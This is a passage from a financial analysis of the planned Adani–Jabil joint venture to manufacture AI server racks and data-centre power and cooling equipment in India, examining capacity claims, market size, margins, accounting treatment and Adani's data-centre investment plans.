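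The share could fall further if NVIDIA takes over some of the work. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025) reported an analyst's suggestion that NVIDIA might supply partners with finished servers for Vera Rubin. If the venture received complete compute trays, it would lose the $48,600 that Morgan Stanley assigns to building them and their main boards, leaving about $101,000, or 1.3% of the price. It would also have less use for its surface-mount lines in NVIDIA racks, but could still use them to make storage and networking equipment, and boards for other companies' chips.

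### Would the venture be "vertically integrated"?

In June, Adani and Jabil described their planned business as a "vertically integrated" manufacturing platform. A vertically integrated company, such as a carmaker that also produces its own steel and engines, owns several successive stages of making a product.

The description is an exaggeration for AI racks. The venture would connect some stages, from attaching components to boards through to starting up the finished rack, but these account for about 2% of what the customer pays. Chips and memory make up 88%, and the venture would not own the stages that produce them.

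If the venture made every power supply and cooling part in the rack as well as assembling it, its share would rise to only about 3.6%. Even that is too high, because it would still have to buy copper, electronic components and other materials. If it made everything in the rack except the processors, networking chips and memory, its share would be 12%.

The phrase fits some of the power and cooling equipment outside the rack better. For example, a single factory can cut a transformer's steel core, wind its copper coils, and assemble and test the unit. It would buy the metal but do much more of the work of turning it into a finished product. A factory that only assembled bought-in cores and coils would add much less. The companies have not said how many of these steps they would take on.

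Assembly matters even though it is a small share of the price. A hyperscaler that has paid $7 million for chips and memory loses money every day they sit idle, so it has good reason to pay for a manufacturer that delivers on time and finds faults early. But the venture could do little to lower the total price, since the rack would be only 2% cheaper even if the venture did all its assembly work for free.

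The plan is better described as broad than as "vertically integrated". The venture would offer many kinds of data centre equipment and the services to install them, but it would not control the most valuable parts of the supply chain. Dastoor's June description of the offering as a "one-stop shop" was more accurate. Other companies already sell such packages. Supermicro, a US server maker, offers Vera Rubin racks with cooling equipment that extends to the outdoor cooling towers, and its staff handle the work from site survey to commissioning, according to its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Adani and Jabil would have to win customers on price, speed or location, because their product range alone would not set them apart.

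## What multi-gigawatt capacity and a $3 trillion market mean

Adani and Jabil want "multi-gigawatt" capacity to make AI racks, and they value the world market at more than $3 trillion over seven years. Even if "multi-gigawatt" means only 2 GW, it could mean anywhere from about 1,400 to 8,800 Vera Rubin racks a year. The $3 trillion is what all buyers might spend, probably including a great deal on chips that the venture would not make.

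### How many racks make a gigawatt

A rack factory's output in gigawatts depends on how much power each rack draws:

number of racks = total power in kilowatts ÷ kilowatts per rack

One gigawatt is a million kilowatts. NVIDIA's Blackwell racks draw about 130 kW each, so a gigawatt can power about 7,700 of them, or about 4,400 Vera Rubin racks at 227 kW each. NVIDIA has also described a future rack that would draw about 600 kW, and a gigawatt could power about 1,700 of those. KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) gives a typical range of 30 to 80 kW for AI racks. At 50 kW each, a gigawatt can power 20,000 racks.

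A factory's capacity in gigawatts can grow even if it makes no more racks, as long as each rack draws more power. A plant that ships 4,400 racks a year has a capacity of 0.6 GW if they are Blackwell racks, 1 GW if they are Vera Rubin racks, and 2.6 GW if they draw 600 kW each. In practice it would ship fewer of the largest racks, which have more parts to fit and test. But Adani and Jabil could still get part of the way to "multi-gigawatt" capacity simply because NVIDIA's newer racks draw more power.

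At Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million each, the 4,400 Vera Rubin racks in one gigawatt would cost their buyers about $34 billion, almost as much as Jabil's total revenue in its last financial year. The assembler's own work on them would come to about $660 million. To make that many in a year of 300 working days, the factory would have to finish about 15 a day.

Companies' own figures for the cost of a gigawatt can be much lower. AM Group (2026), an Indian energy company, plans a 1 GW AI computing hub near Delhi for about $25 billion, less than the racks alone would cost at Morgan Stanley's price. The company may expect cheaper racks, but its 1 GW may also include power for the whole site, not just the computers.

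### What the gigawatts could measure

A data centre uses electricity for cooling and other equipment as well as for computers. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power of the whole site divided by the power that reaches the computers. KPMG gives a target of less than 1.3 for an AI data centre. At exactly 1.3, a 1 GW site has about 770 megawatts (MW) for computers, enough for 3,400 Vera Rubin racks instead of the 4,400 that the full 1 GW could power.

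The June release did not specify which kind of power the companies meant. Evertiq reported in October that the factories' capacity would support "computing systems with a combined power capacity of several gigawatts", which suggests that the figure counts only the computers' power. That measure also suits a rack factory better, because the racks' power does not depend on how the customer cools the building.

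It matters much more whether the figure is a yearly rate or a running total. Manufacturers normally state capacity as a rate. Solar panel makers, including Adani, rate their factories by the gigawatts of panels they can produce in a year. On this reading, a 2 GW rack factory could make 2 GW of racks every year. But in June the companies said only that they planned "multi-GW of high-density AI Rack manufacturing capacity", and Odisha Diary's *Adani Enterprises, Jabil Sign MoU for 50:50 Data Centre Hardware Joint Venture* (2026) described a "multi-gigawatt AI infrastructure platform". Neither phrase gives a time period, so the companies could also mean the total they hope to ship over several years.

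The table shows how much this changes the plan, using 2 GW as the minimum for "multi-gigawatt". It assumes Vera Rubin racks, a PUE of 1.3 and, for the running total, five years of production.

| What "2 GW" means | Racks per year | Price to buyers per year | Assembler's work per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer power, every year | 8,800 | $69 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Whole-site power, every year | 6,800 | $53 billion | $1.0 billion |
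| Computer power, total over five years | 1,800 | $14 billion | $260 million |
| Whole-site power, total over five years | 1,400 | $11 billion | $200 million |

The largest interpretation is more than six times the smallest, but a factory of either size would be a big business by Indian standards. In February, the chip designer AMD (2026) and Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, announced a plan to install 200 MW of AI racks in India. Each year, a factory that made 2 GW could fill ten such orders, and one that matched the smallest interpretation could fill one or two.

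### The forecast of 5 to 8 GW in India

The companies say that India will have 5 to 8 GW of data centre capacity by 2030. They cite only "industry forecasts", and the range seems to combine several of them. The investment bank Jefferies forecast 8 GW, according to The Tribune's *India's data centre capacity set to grow 5x to 8GW by 2030*, and the property consultancy Vestian forecast 5 GW, according to Editorji's *India's Data Centre capacity to reach 5 GW by 2030*. A report that an Indian minister launched in May 2026 gave a similar range of 4 to 8 GW, according to IANS's *India’s data centre capacity likely to grow up to 8 GW*.

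Other forecasts range from about 4 to 12 GW. *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (Tripathi, Bagui and colleagues, 2026) cites projections of 4.5 to 6.5 GW. KPMG expects 7 to 7.5 GW, Deloitte's *Powering Asia Pacific's data centre boom* forecasts 8 to 10 GW, and the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects 12 GW. The Indian government's Economic Survey of January 2026 seems to contain two forecasts. Deccan Herald's *Economic Survey 2025-26 large growth opportunity in data centres says Nasscom* reported about 8 GW from it, and Padmanabhan (2026), in *Economic Survey flags power, water, GPU bottlenecks*, reported about 4 GW.

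Forecasters do not agree on how much data centre capacity India has now. Padmanabhan gave the Survey's figure as 1,280 MW in June 2025, but IANS's *India's data centre capacity likely to surge 40 pc annually* (2026) reports a Wood Mackenzie figure of 2.2 GW for 2025. Part of the gap is probably due to whether they count data centres that companies run for themselves. Digital India's *Data centre capacity in the country has increased* gives the government's round figure of 1,500 MW for 2025, up from 375 MW in 2020.

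A good recent estimate, from the property firm Savills, is that India had 1.8 GW of working data centre capacity in mid-2026, counting power for computers but not for cooling. Owners added 258 MW in the first half of the year, 59% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Indian Infrastructure's *India’s data centre capacity additions grow 59 per cent in H1 2026* (2026). KPMG's figures are similar. It reports that India added more than 500 MW in the latest financial year, but its own series rises by only 400 MW, from 1.5 to 1.9 GW.

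India is therefore adding about half a gigawatt a year. To grow from 1.8 GW in mid-2026 to 5 GW at the end of 2030, it would have to add an average of 0.7 GW a year, or almost 1.4 GW a year to reach 8 GW. If yearly additions grew by 30% each year, India would have about 6 GW at the end of 2030. If they kept growing by 59%, it would have more than 9 GW.

Announced projects could support the higher forecasts only if nearly all of them go ahead. The bank Macquarie counted 1.4 GW in operation, 1.4 GW under construction and nearly 5 GW in planning, according to Construction World's *India’s data centre capacity to rise fivefold by 2030*. These total about 7.8 GW, so India would need to finish almost every planned project to approach 8 GW. Vestian counted far less, just over 700 MW under construction and 1.2 GW planned. It also expected India to add only 2 to 3 GW over the next five to seven years,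 for a total of at most 4.6 GW, which is short of Vestian's own forecast for 2030.

ICRA's *Data Centres* (2025) also gives a cautious forecast. The rating agency expects India's third-party data centres, excluding those that companies build for their own use, to reach only about 2.5 GW by March 2028. If that were India's whole capacity, the country would then have to add about 2 GW a year to reach 8 GW by the end of 2030, or 0.9 GW a year to reach 5 GW.

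A range of 5 to 8 GW is reasonable, though the lower half seems more likely. Reaching the lower half requires building to speed up, which is already happening. To reach the top, India would need enough power, water and GPUs for almost every project at once, and the Economic Survey warned about shortages of all three.

### When the venture would have to export

The forecast cannot be compared directly with the factories' output, because 8 GW is India's total expected capacity in 2030, including the 1.8 GW it already has. Many of the data centres will also hold ordinary servers, and KPMG expects AI to use about 55% of India's capacity by 2030. It also estimates that owners could upgrade only 25% to 30% of existing capacity to run AI, so most AI racks will have to go into new buildings.

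The table estimates how much of a 2 GW yearly output the venture would have to sell abroad. The estimates for the 5 GW and 8 GW forecasts use KPMG's 55% share and assume that India has about 0.3 GW of AI capacity today. Wood Mackenzie forecasts AI capacity separately, from 275 MW in 2025 to 6,546 MW in 2030.

| Indian capacity in 2030 | New AI capacity per year | Exports if the venture made every Indian AI rack | Exports if it made a third of them |
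|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 0.5 GW | 73% | 91% |
| 8 GW | 0.9 GW | 54% | 85% |
| 12 GW (Wood Mackenzie) | 1.3 GW | 37% | 79% |

Even on Wood Mackenzie's forecast, India could not absorb 2 GW of new racks a year. If India reached 8 GW, the venture would have to export any output above about 0.9 GW a year, even with no competitors. With a third of the market, still a very good result for a new company, it would have to export any output above 0.3 GW a year.

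Sales to Adani's own data centres would not change this much. AdaniConneX has customer orders for just over 560 MW, according to Adani Enterprises' *Business Segment Performance Review*. A factory making 2 GW of racks a year could supply all of that in less than four months, and the tenants might buy their racks elsewhere.

A data centre building can last for decades, but its owner or tenants may replace the AI computers after about five years. Racks installed in Indian data centres in 2027 could therefore lead to replacement orders in the early 2030s, though these would come too late to fill the factories at the start.

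If 2 GW is a total over five years, the venture would make 0.4 GW a year. Indian buyers might take all of it, but only if the venture won between 44% and 74% of the country's AI rack orders. The companies' more cautious October wording about exports fits this smaller plan better than it fits a factory making 2 GW every year, which would mainly be an exporter.

### What the $3 trillion covers

Divided evenly over seven years, $3 trillion is about $430 billion a year. In June Adani Enterprises called the $3 trillion a "global market opportunity" without giving a source. In October IANS attributed the number to the companies, and Evertiq described it as the market for "AI computing infrastructure". The companies have not published a list of the products the number covers.

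The $430 billion a year is a cautious estimate if it includes everything that goes into an AI data centre. NVIDIA's data centre revenue was $89 billion in one quarter, an annual rate of $356 billion, which is more than 80% of the companies' figure. According to Morgan Stanley's breakdown, the parts NVIDIA designs make up about 62% of the price of a Vera Rubin rack. If that share held for everything NVIDIA sells for data centres, buyers would already be spending about $570 billion a year on the finished systems. This estimate is rough because NVIDIA also sells chips and networking equipment for other kinds of computer.

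Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also spend more than this. Together they planned well over $600 billion of capital spending for 2026. That also covers land, ordinary servers and Amazon's warehouses, but even if only two-thirds went on AI data centres, these four companies would account for almost all of the $430 billion.

Independent forecasts are also higher. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2025 that the world would need to invest $5.2 trillion in data centres for AI by 2030, with scenarios ranging from $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion. It expected about 60% of the $5.2 trillion, or $3.1 trillion, to go on chips and computing hardware. Adani and Jabil may therefore have used a similar definition, although their figure covers different years.

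KPMG's estimate of the global data centre market is much lower, at about $160 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2030, probably because it measures rent, which excludes the tenants' computers. KPMG labels its matching figures for India a "rental opportunity". Both estimates could easily be right, since they probably define the market differently.

The $3 trillion figure is therefore believable as total spending on AI computing, but it would be far too high as an estimate of the market for the venture's products.

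### From the world market to the venture's revenue

At $34 billion per gigawatt, $430 billion a year would buy about 12.5 GW of Vera Rubin racks. A venture that made 2 GW a year would need 16% of that market, a very large share for a newcomer competing with experienced Taiwanese manufacturers. This is another reason to treat 2 GW a year as a distant goal, if that is even what the companies mean.

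Most of that money would pass through the venture to the makers of chips and memory. The table below shows how much the $430 billion shrinks, assuming that buyers spend all of it on racks like Vera Rubin. The last two shares are purely illustrative.

| Part of the market | Amount per year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $430 billion | All spent on AI racks |
| Assembly and testing | $8.2 billion | 1.9% of the price, from Morgan Stanley |
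| Work open to a new supplier | $2.1 billion | A quarter of buyers would consider one |
| Work the venture wins | $0.2 billion | It wins a tenth of that |

Many buyers would stay with their current manufacturers, which already know their designs and have passed their tests. A hyperscaler might spend months approving a new factory and would risk delays to racks worth millions of dollars each. It would be more willing to consider a new supplier if its existing ones had no capacity left or if it wanted to depend less on one country.

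The venture's revenue could depend heavily on who buys the parts. In this example, it would assemble 2.5% of the world's AI racks. If it bought all the parts and sold finished racks, it would report revenue of almost $11 billion a year. If its customers bought the parts and paid it only for assembly, it would report about $200 million for the same work. Its profit might be similar either way, so revenue forecasts for the venture will mean little unless the companies explain who buys the chips.

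Power and cooling equipment would add to this, and the venture would do more of the manufacturing itself. KPMG estimates that India will spend about $90 billion on building data centres by 2035, not counting the computers. Of this, $12 billion would go on power infrastructure outside the data centre, $18 billion on power equipment inside it and $24 billion on cooling. The venture plans to make products in all three groups, but the $54 billion total also includes items not on its product list, such as power lines, batteries and diesel generators.

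A new supplier could not compete equally well in every part of this market. KPMG reports that three companies have 65% to 70% of the market for backup and other critical power equipment. Cooling is also highly concentrated, but India imports almost all of its liquid-cooling equipment, and specialist firms are challenging the large suppliers. Liquid cooling may therefore be easier to enter than conventional power equipment, especially since Jabil already owns Mikros.

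### What happens if spending slows

There is strong evidence that demand is high now. Tenants had taken 97% of India's colocation space when Jefferies studied it, according to The Tribune. Lengthening waits for memory and circuit boards also suggest that buyers want more equipment than the industry can make. Indian rules that require some data to stay in the country should support local demand even if spending slows elsewhere.

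The doubts are mostly about whether this spending can continue. By late 2026, investors were less sure that AI services would earn enough to repay the money going into data centres. The largest technology companies can pay for much of their building with profits from their other businesses, but many other companies depend on borrowing. A developer might borrow to build a data centre because an AI company has promised to rent it, while the AI company relies on investors' money for the rent. If those investors pull out, the AI company cannot pay, the developer cannot repay its loan, and both cancel their orders for equipment.

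India is exposed to this too. KPMG counted more than $120 billion of investment commitments in Indian data centres up to March 2026. Hyperscalers made $50 billion to $55 billion of these commitments, and Indian conglomerates and data centre operators made the rest. The conglomerates and operators often build for tenants, so they could delay projects if the tenants became cautious.

Equipment makers suffer more than data centre owners when growth slows, because most of their sales depend on new capacity. Suppose the world adds 20 GW of data centres one year and 15 GW the next. Total capacity is still growing, but rack and transformer makers sell a quarter less. If additions stopped, data centre owners could keep collecting rent, while equipment makers would have only replacement orders.

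After the dot-com crash of 2000, India added only about 75 MW of data centres in seven years, according to KPMG. Jabil's revenue fell by almost a fifth in its 2002 financial year, when telecoms companies cut back on equipment. The comparison has limits, because today's biggest buyers are far more profitable than many telecoms companies were then. But Jabil's decline shows that a contract manufacturer can lose a lot of work quickly when one industry stops building.

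The value of the market could also fall without hurting the venture much. Memory makes up about a quarter of the price of a Vera Rubin rack. If memory prices halved, the rack would cost about 13% less, but the assembler would do the same work. Rising memory prices could likewise push the market past $3 trillion without adding any racks to build. The number of racks is therefore a better guide to the venture's prospects than how much buyers spend.

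Timing is a bigger problem, because the venture would miss the part of the forecast with the best evidence behind it. Even on Jabil's timetable, it would contribute little before September 2027. By then, more than a year of the seven-year forecast will have passed, along with about $540 billion of the $3 trillion if spending is even. Today's orders are good evidence of demand in 2027 but weak evidence of demand in 2030, when the factories might be reaching full output.

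Adani and Jabil could reduce this risk by building in stages. A first line with a capacity of 0.3 GW a year would need orders for about 1,300 Vera Rubin racks annually, which one or two large customers could provide. The partners could add lines as orders came in. If they built for 2 GW a year from the start and received orders for only 0.3 GW, the factories would run at 15% of capacity while the partners paid for all the buildings, test bays and electrical connections.

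## How Jabil would earn money from the venture

Jabil would receive half the venture's profit, and could also charge for anything it sold to the venture, such as cold plates, design work or management. Contract manufacturers keep only a small part of their revenue as profit, so even a successful venture might not change Jabil's earnings much. In the example below, a venture with sales of $3 billion a year adds about 3% to those earnings.

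### Large revenue, thin margins

A contract manufacturer spends most of what its customers pay on parts. The table shows where each $100 of Jabil's revenue went in the nine months to 31 May 2026, calculated from its accounts published in June (Jabil, 2026).

| Use of the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Parts, factory labour and other production costs | $90.86 |
| Sales and administration | $4.00 |
| Research and development | $0.09 |
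| Restructuring, acquisitions and related charges | $0.70 |
| Interest and similar costs | $0.85 |
| Income tax | $0.96 |
| **Net profit** | **$2.54** |

Jabil spends almost nothing on research because it mainly builds what its customers have designed. Unlike a company that sells its own brand of server, it does not pay for the design or risk being left with machines that nobody wants. But it has little protection if its costs rise. At an operating margin of 5.8%, a 1% rise in costs that Jabil could not pass on would cut its operating profit by about a sixth.

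Jabil prefers to report a "core" operating margin, which leaves out restructuring charges, share-based pay and some costs of past acquisitions. In June it forecast a core margin of 5.8% for its 2026 financial year, which ended on 31 August, and more than 6% for 2027. Under standard accounting rules, the 2026 margin was about 4.7%, or $1.7 billion on revenue of $36.0 billion, according to Baystreet.ca's *Jabil Capsizes on Q4 Figures* (2026). The standard margin is a better guide to what shareholders earn, since Jabil has had restructuring charges two years in a row.

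The margin also depends on who buys the chips. Morgan Stanley estimates that an assembler does about $150,000 of work on a $7.8 million Vera Rubin rack. If $40,000 of that were profit, the assembler's margin would be 27% when the customer supplies the parts and pays only for the work, but 0.5% when the assembler buys everything and resells it.

Jabil's Intelligent Infrastructure division, which includes its AI business, had a core margin of 6.1% in the three months to May, according to LSEG's transcript of the June call. A business that bought all the parts for racks like these and sold the finished racks could not earn that much, because all of the assembler's work makes up only 1.9% of the price. The division must get much of its revenue from other products, or from racks for which the customer supplies the most expensive parts. Jabil moved some of its cloud work to customer-supplied parts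 in the early 2020s, which reduced its revenue but also the cash it had to spend on inventory.

That cash matters a great deal because a manufacturer in this industry has to hold parts until the last ones arrive, then hold finished machines until they ship. At the end of May Jabil had $5.9 billion of inventory, up from $4.7 billion nine months earlier. Its chief financial officer, Greg Hebard, said this amounted to 68 days of stock after subtracting customers' deposits, against a target of 55 to 60 days, and blamed the excess on the timing of shipments. Each day of production costs Jabil about $88 million, so the excess tied up between $0.7 billion and $1.1 billion.

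Suppliers finance much of Jabil's production. Jabil owed them $11.9 billion at the end of May, twice the value of its inventory, so it can sell many products before it has to pay for the parts in them. A new company in India would not automatically get the same terms, particularly from chip and memory makers that already have more orders than they can fill.

### Customers and rivals

In June Jabil expected AI-related revenue of $13.6 billion for its 2026 financial year, up from $9 billion the year before. The actual figure was probably higher, since total revenue for the last quarter was about $1 billion above the middle of Jabil's forecast. Jabil expects total revenue to rise 24% to $44.5 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Jabil forecasts full-year results above estimates on AI data center demand*. Dastoor said in June that AI revenue would grow at a similar rate to 2026, or about 50%,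 which would provide roughly $7 billion of the $8.5 billion increase.

Jabil's growth therefore already depends heavily on AI. Its shares fell about 9% after the September results, even though revenue and profit beat analysts' expectations. StockStory's *JBL Q3 Deep Dive* (2026) attributed the fall to doubts about whether such rapid expansion could last. The venture would increase Jabil's exposure to that risk.

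Jabil's five largest customers provided about 36% of its revenue in its 2025 financial year, according to *Concentration of Risk and Segment Data*, part of its annual filing. StockStory reported that by September 2026, four customers were each bringing in more than $1 billion a year in AI revenue. Amazon is almost certainly one of Jabil's hyperscale customers, though Jabil did not name them on the June call. Since the end of 2024, Amazon has held a right to buy Jabil shares, and the number it can buy grows as it spends more with Jabil.

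Jabil usually wins a hyperscaler as a customer with one product and then tries to sell it more products. One relationship that began this way now includes a large storage business, with production in Mexico. Jabil won its third hyperscaler customer in the spring of 2026. Dastoor expected that customer to bring in a couple of hundred million dollars in the 2027 financial year and at least $1 billion in 2028.

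These customers would be the venture's most promising buyers, because they have already tested Jabil's work. But Jabil would keep all of the profit on anything they ordered from its own factories. If Jabil owned half of the venture, it would earn as much from $1 billion of orders at its own factories as from $2 billion of orders at the venture, assuming the same margin. Jabil therefore has good reason to give the venture only work that its other factories could not take, such as orders from customers who want their racks made in India, though Adani would presumably want the venture to get more work than that.

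Jabil's existing work in India is mainly evidence that it can make complicated electronics there. Its factories produce equipment for Ethernet and InfiniBand, the two main kinds of network that connect servers in an AI data centre. Jabil's networking revenue rose by more than 50% in the three months to May, which Hebard attributed partly to India. StockStory reported that new capacity in India, Mexico and South-East Asia had opened ahead of schedule.

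This record should reassure customers about hiring, training and importing parts. It is weaker evidence about AI racks, which need liquid cooling, longer tests and much more power. Dastoor said that Jabil had proved it could make the racks in the United States, so the venture would have to transfer that experience to India.

Jabil's main rivals in AI racks are mostly Taiwanese. Foxconn is the largest, with 2025 revenue of roughly $260 billion, about seven times Jabil's. Quanta, Wistron and its affiliate Wiwynn also build AI servers and racks on a large scale. They have worked closely with NVIDIA or the hyperscalers through several generations of equipment, and their size helps them get scarce parts. Some of them also manufacture in India.

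Jabil has North American competitors too. Celestica, based in Canada, makes servers and network switches for hyperscalers. Sanmina bought the manufacturing business of ZT Systems, a specialist in AI racks, from AMD in 2025. Flex resembles Jabil most closely. It has bought the liquid-cooling company JetCool and the power-equipment maker Anord Mardix, much as Jabil bought Mikros and Hanley.

In June, a Bank of America analyst asked Dastoor what gave Jabil the "right to win" when so many companies were building GPU racks. Dastoor answered that Jabil could supply computers, storage, networking, power and cooling as one system. This is an advantage over a company that only assembles servers, but Flex can offer much the same. The partnership with Adani is the more distinctive part of the plan.

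### Whether the factories would fit Jabil's budget

Jabil calls itself asset-light, meaning it needs little investment in buildings and equipment for each dollar of revenue. At the end of May, these had a book value of $2.9 billion, or about 8 cents per dollar of annual revenue. Jabil aims to keep capital spending between 1.5% and 2% of revenue. This leaves more cash for other uses, including share buybacks, on which it spent $891 million in the nine months to May.

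On 17 June an analyst asked how the Adani plan could fit that budget, since a multi-gigawatt project "sounds pretty capital intensive". The structure was still undecided, but Dastoor felt comfortable with the 1.5% to 2% range because Jabil had been making the same kinds of product for three or four years without exceeding it. He said the venture would differ only in its scale, which would be "enormous".

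The analyst was asking about scale. If a company needs 8 cents of plant for each dollar of sales, it has to spend that money before the sales begin. A company that is growing steadily can spread this spending over many projects, but one very large project could use up most of a year's budget.

With forecast revenue of $44.5 billion, Jabil's range allows it to spend between $670 million and $890 million in its 2027 financial year. This has to cover more than 100 sites, including new capacity in North Carolina and Memphis. Hebard said Jabil could stay within the range while adding about 10% to its floor space. Jabil has recently spent less than the range allows. In the nine months to May, it spent $278 million, or 1.1% of revenue, after subtracting proceeds from property sales.

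The companies still had not disclosed an investment amount by 21 October, according to Insider Monkey's *Jabil (JBL) Guides to 24% Growth*. For comparison, Jabil announced in 2025 that it would invest $500 million over several years in the south-eastern United States, mainly for AI and cloud equipment. Dastoor expects the North Carolina factory in that programme to reach about $3 billion in annual sales in its third year.

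The table shows Jabil's yearly payment at two possible costs for the Indian factories and compares it with the company's 2027 budget. It assumes the partners spend the money evenly over two years. In the last column, the venture borrows half the money and the partners split the rest.

| Cost of the factories | Jabil pays for everything | Jabil pays half, after borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $300 million a year (34–45% of budget) | $75 million a year (8–11%) |
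| $2 billion | $1 billion a year (112–150%) | $250 million a year (28–37%) |

Jabil could not build the larger project alone and stay within its spending range, but it could afford either project if Adani paid half and banks lent to the venture. Adani could reduce Jabil's payments further by constructing the buildings and renting them to the venture. Dastoor's answer is therefore believable if most of the cost is shared with Adani or borrowed by the venture, though it would be hard to believe if Jabil had to pay for a multi-gigawatt factory by itself.

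Inventory could be harder to finance than the factories, and the capital spending range does not include it. One gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks would cost buyers about $34 billion. If the venture bought all the parts for that many racks each year and held them for 60 days, it would have about $5.6 billion of stock, almost as much as Jabil holds worldwide. Supplier credit and customer deposits might cover part of this, but the partners would have to fund the rest. A venture this size can be asset-light only if customers supply the chips or pay for them in advance.

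### What Jabil would report

The amount of the venture's revenue and profit that appears in Jabil's published results would depend on how much control Jabil has over it. Under American accounting rules, a company must consolidate a business that it controls, which means it reports all of that business's revenue and costs as its own and then subtracts the other owners' share of the profit. A company that has significant influence over a business but not control normally uses the equity method. It reports only its share of the profit, usually on a single line, and none of the revenue.

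Contracts can give a company control of a venture even if it owns exactly half. Roughly, a partner has control if it can direct the activities that most affect the venture's results and stands to gain or lose significantly from them. If Adani and Jabil had to agree on budgets, major customers and new factories, neither would have control, and Jabil would use the equity method. If Jabil could decide these things by itself, it might have to consolidate the venture. The equity method is more likely for an equal partnership, but the accounting will depend on the terms of the definitive agreement.

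The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from the companies. Suppose the factories cost $600 million, half of it borrowed, and customers supply the chips. The venture has sales of $3 billion a year from assembling racks and making power and cooling equipment. Its operating margin is 6%, close to Jabil's own, so it earns $180 million. It pays $20 million in interest and $40 million in tax, leaving a profit of $120 million, half of which belongs to Jabil.

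| In Jabil's accounts | If Jabil consolidates the venture | Under the equity method |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3 billion | None |
| Operating profit | $180 million | Usually none |
| Adani's share of the profit | $60 million, subtracted | Not included |
| Profit for Jabil's shareholders | $60 million | $60 million |

Jabil's shareholders would earn the same $60 million whether or not Jabil consolidates the venture. That is about 56 cents a share, compared with the adjusted earnings of $17.55 a share that Jabil has forecast for its 2027 financial year. Consolidation would make the venture look much more important, because it would add $3 billion, or almost 7%, to Jabil's forecast revenue.

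Jabil would put $150 million into the factories and earn $60 million a year, a yearly return of 40% on the factories alone. The venture would also need stock, and at Jabil's ratio of production costs to revenue, 60 days of stock would cost about $450 million. If suppliers gave no credit, Jabil would have to provide another $225 million, and its yearly return would fall to 16%. The venture's credit terms with suppliers could therefore matter more to Jabil than the price of the buildings.

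The accounting method also affects the analyst's question, because under the equity method, money that Jabil paid into the venture would count as an investment in another company, not as capital spending. Jabil could put in hundreds of millions of dollars without changing its capital spending range of 1.5% to 2%. That range already excludes acquisitions, on which Jabil spent $852 million in the nine months to May, more than twice what it spent on plant.

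Jabil's preferred measure of cash flow would also exclude these payments, because it subtracts capital spending but not investments in other companies. Investors would have to find them elsewhere in the cash flow statement. They would also need to check whether Jabil had guaranteed any of the venture's loans, since under the equity method those loans would not appear among Jabil's debts.

Jabil could earn more by selling to the venture. If it supplied $100 million of cold plates and power equipment at a 10% margin, it would make $10 million before tax, one-sixth as much as its share of profit in the example. It would report those sales as its own revenue but have to delay recording part of the profit on anything the venture had not yet used or sold. Power and cooling products are attractive for this because Hanley's margins were already above 10%, according to Dastoor.

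### When the income could start

In June, Dastoor expected meaningful income from the venture no earlier than the 2028 financial year, which runs from September 2027 to August 2028. He saw factory capacity as the main constraint. Later statements do not seem to have changed that timing. StockStory's account of the September results call covers Jabil's new capacity in India but does not mention Adani, and the reports of the October memorandum gave no new date.

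The schedule is possible but tight. If the partners sign a definitive agreement at the end of March 2027, start building at once, and take the 12 to 18 months that Dastoor gave for a new building in North Carolina, the Indian factory would open between March and September 2028. If it then needed about four months to reach its planned output, as the existing North Carolina project does, it would reach that level between July 2028 and January 2029.

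Jabil's 2028 financial year would therefore include at most about one month of full production. In the example above, one month would bring Jabil $5 million, or about 0.3% of its forecast earnings for 2027. Income large enough for investors to notice is more likely in the 2029 financial year, unless the partners find a quicker way to start.

The easiest way would be to use an existing building. Jabil is already considering this in North Carolina, where Dastoor said it was looking at "readily available" facilities instead of waiting for new construction. In India, the partners would need a building with strong floors, enough water for cooling and an electrical connection large enough to test racks at full power.

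## What Adani brings: data centres, energy and capital

Adani has experience building large industrial sites, so it could probably provide a suitable building sooner than Jabil could alone. It could also afford its half of the cost of the factories. Adani's data centres will need many transformers, switchgear panels and cooling units, and the venture could supply some of them. The data centres are much less likely to lead to guaranteed orders for AI racks, because tenants usually choose those themselves.

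### What the $100 billion covers

In February 2026, Adani Group pledged $100 billion for AI-ready data centres by 2035, which Adani Enterprises described as "direct investment". The company expected this to "catalyse" another $150 billion of spending on server manufacturing, electrical equipment, cloud services and supporting industries. Business Today (2026) presented the $150 billion as a further investment outlined by the group, but the word "catalyse" suggests that other companies would spend much of it.

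The plan starts from what Adani Enterprises called AdaniConneX's "existing 2 GW" and ends at 5 GW, with no targets in between. Most of the 2 GW must still be under construction or planned. India's technology ministry put the whole country's capacity at 1.57 GW in August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports AdaniConneX Seeks About $1.5 Billion for Data-Center Growth* (2026). Business Standard's *Adani firm gets approval for ₹1.04 trillion Odisha data centre park* (2026) reported that AdaniConneX had only one working site in September. If almost all of the 5 GW has yet to open, the group has to open about 0.5 GW a year until the end of 2035, as much as all of India adds now.

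Dividing $100 billion by 5 GW gives $20 billion per gigawatt. The table compares this with other Indian projects, including a plan for Telangana. Prokerala's *Plan to invest Rs 1 lakh crore in Telangana's data centre business* (2026) reports that the group announced that plan on 7 December.

| Project | Capacity | Announced cost | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaniConneX, Telangana | 1.5 GW | ₹1 trillion ($11 billion) | $7 billion |
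| Adani Group, Odisha | 1 GW | ₹1.04 trillion ($12 billion) | $12 billion |
| Adani Group and Google, Visakhapatnam | About 1 GW | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| **Adani Group, whole plan** | **5 GW** | **$100 billion** | **$20 billion** |
| Sentraforge AI, Odisha | 0.12 GW | ₹226 billion ($2.5 billion) | $21 billion |
| AM Group, near Delhi | 1 GW | $25 billion | $25 billion |

The developers have mostly not said whether these sums include computers, but rack prices give a good indication. At Morgan Stanley's prices, filling a 1 GW site with Vera Rubin racks would cost about $26.5 billion, assuming that 770 MW of its power reaches the computers. The Telangana and Odisha budgets are so far below this that they must be mainly for land, buildings, power and cooling. Adding the racks to those budgets brings the total to between $34 billion and $38 billion per gigawatt. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's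 chief executive, gave analysts a higher figure in August 2025: $50 billion to $60 billion for a gigawatt of AI data centre, including its computers.

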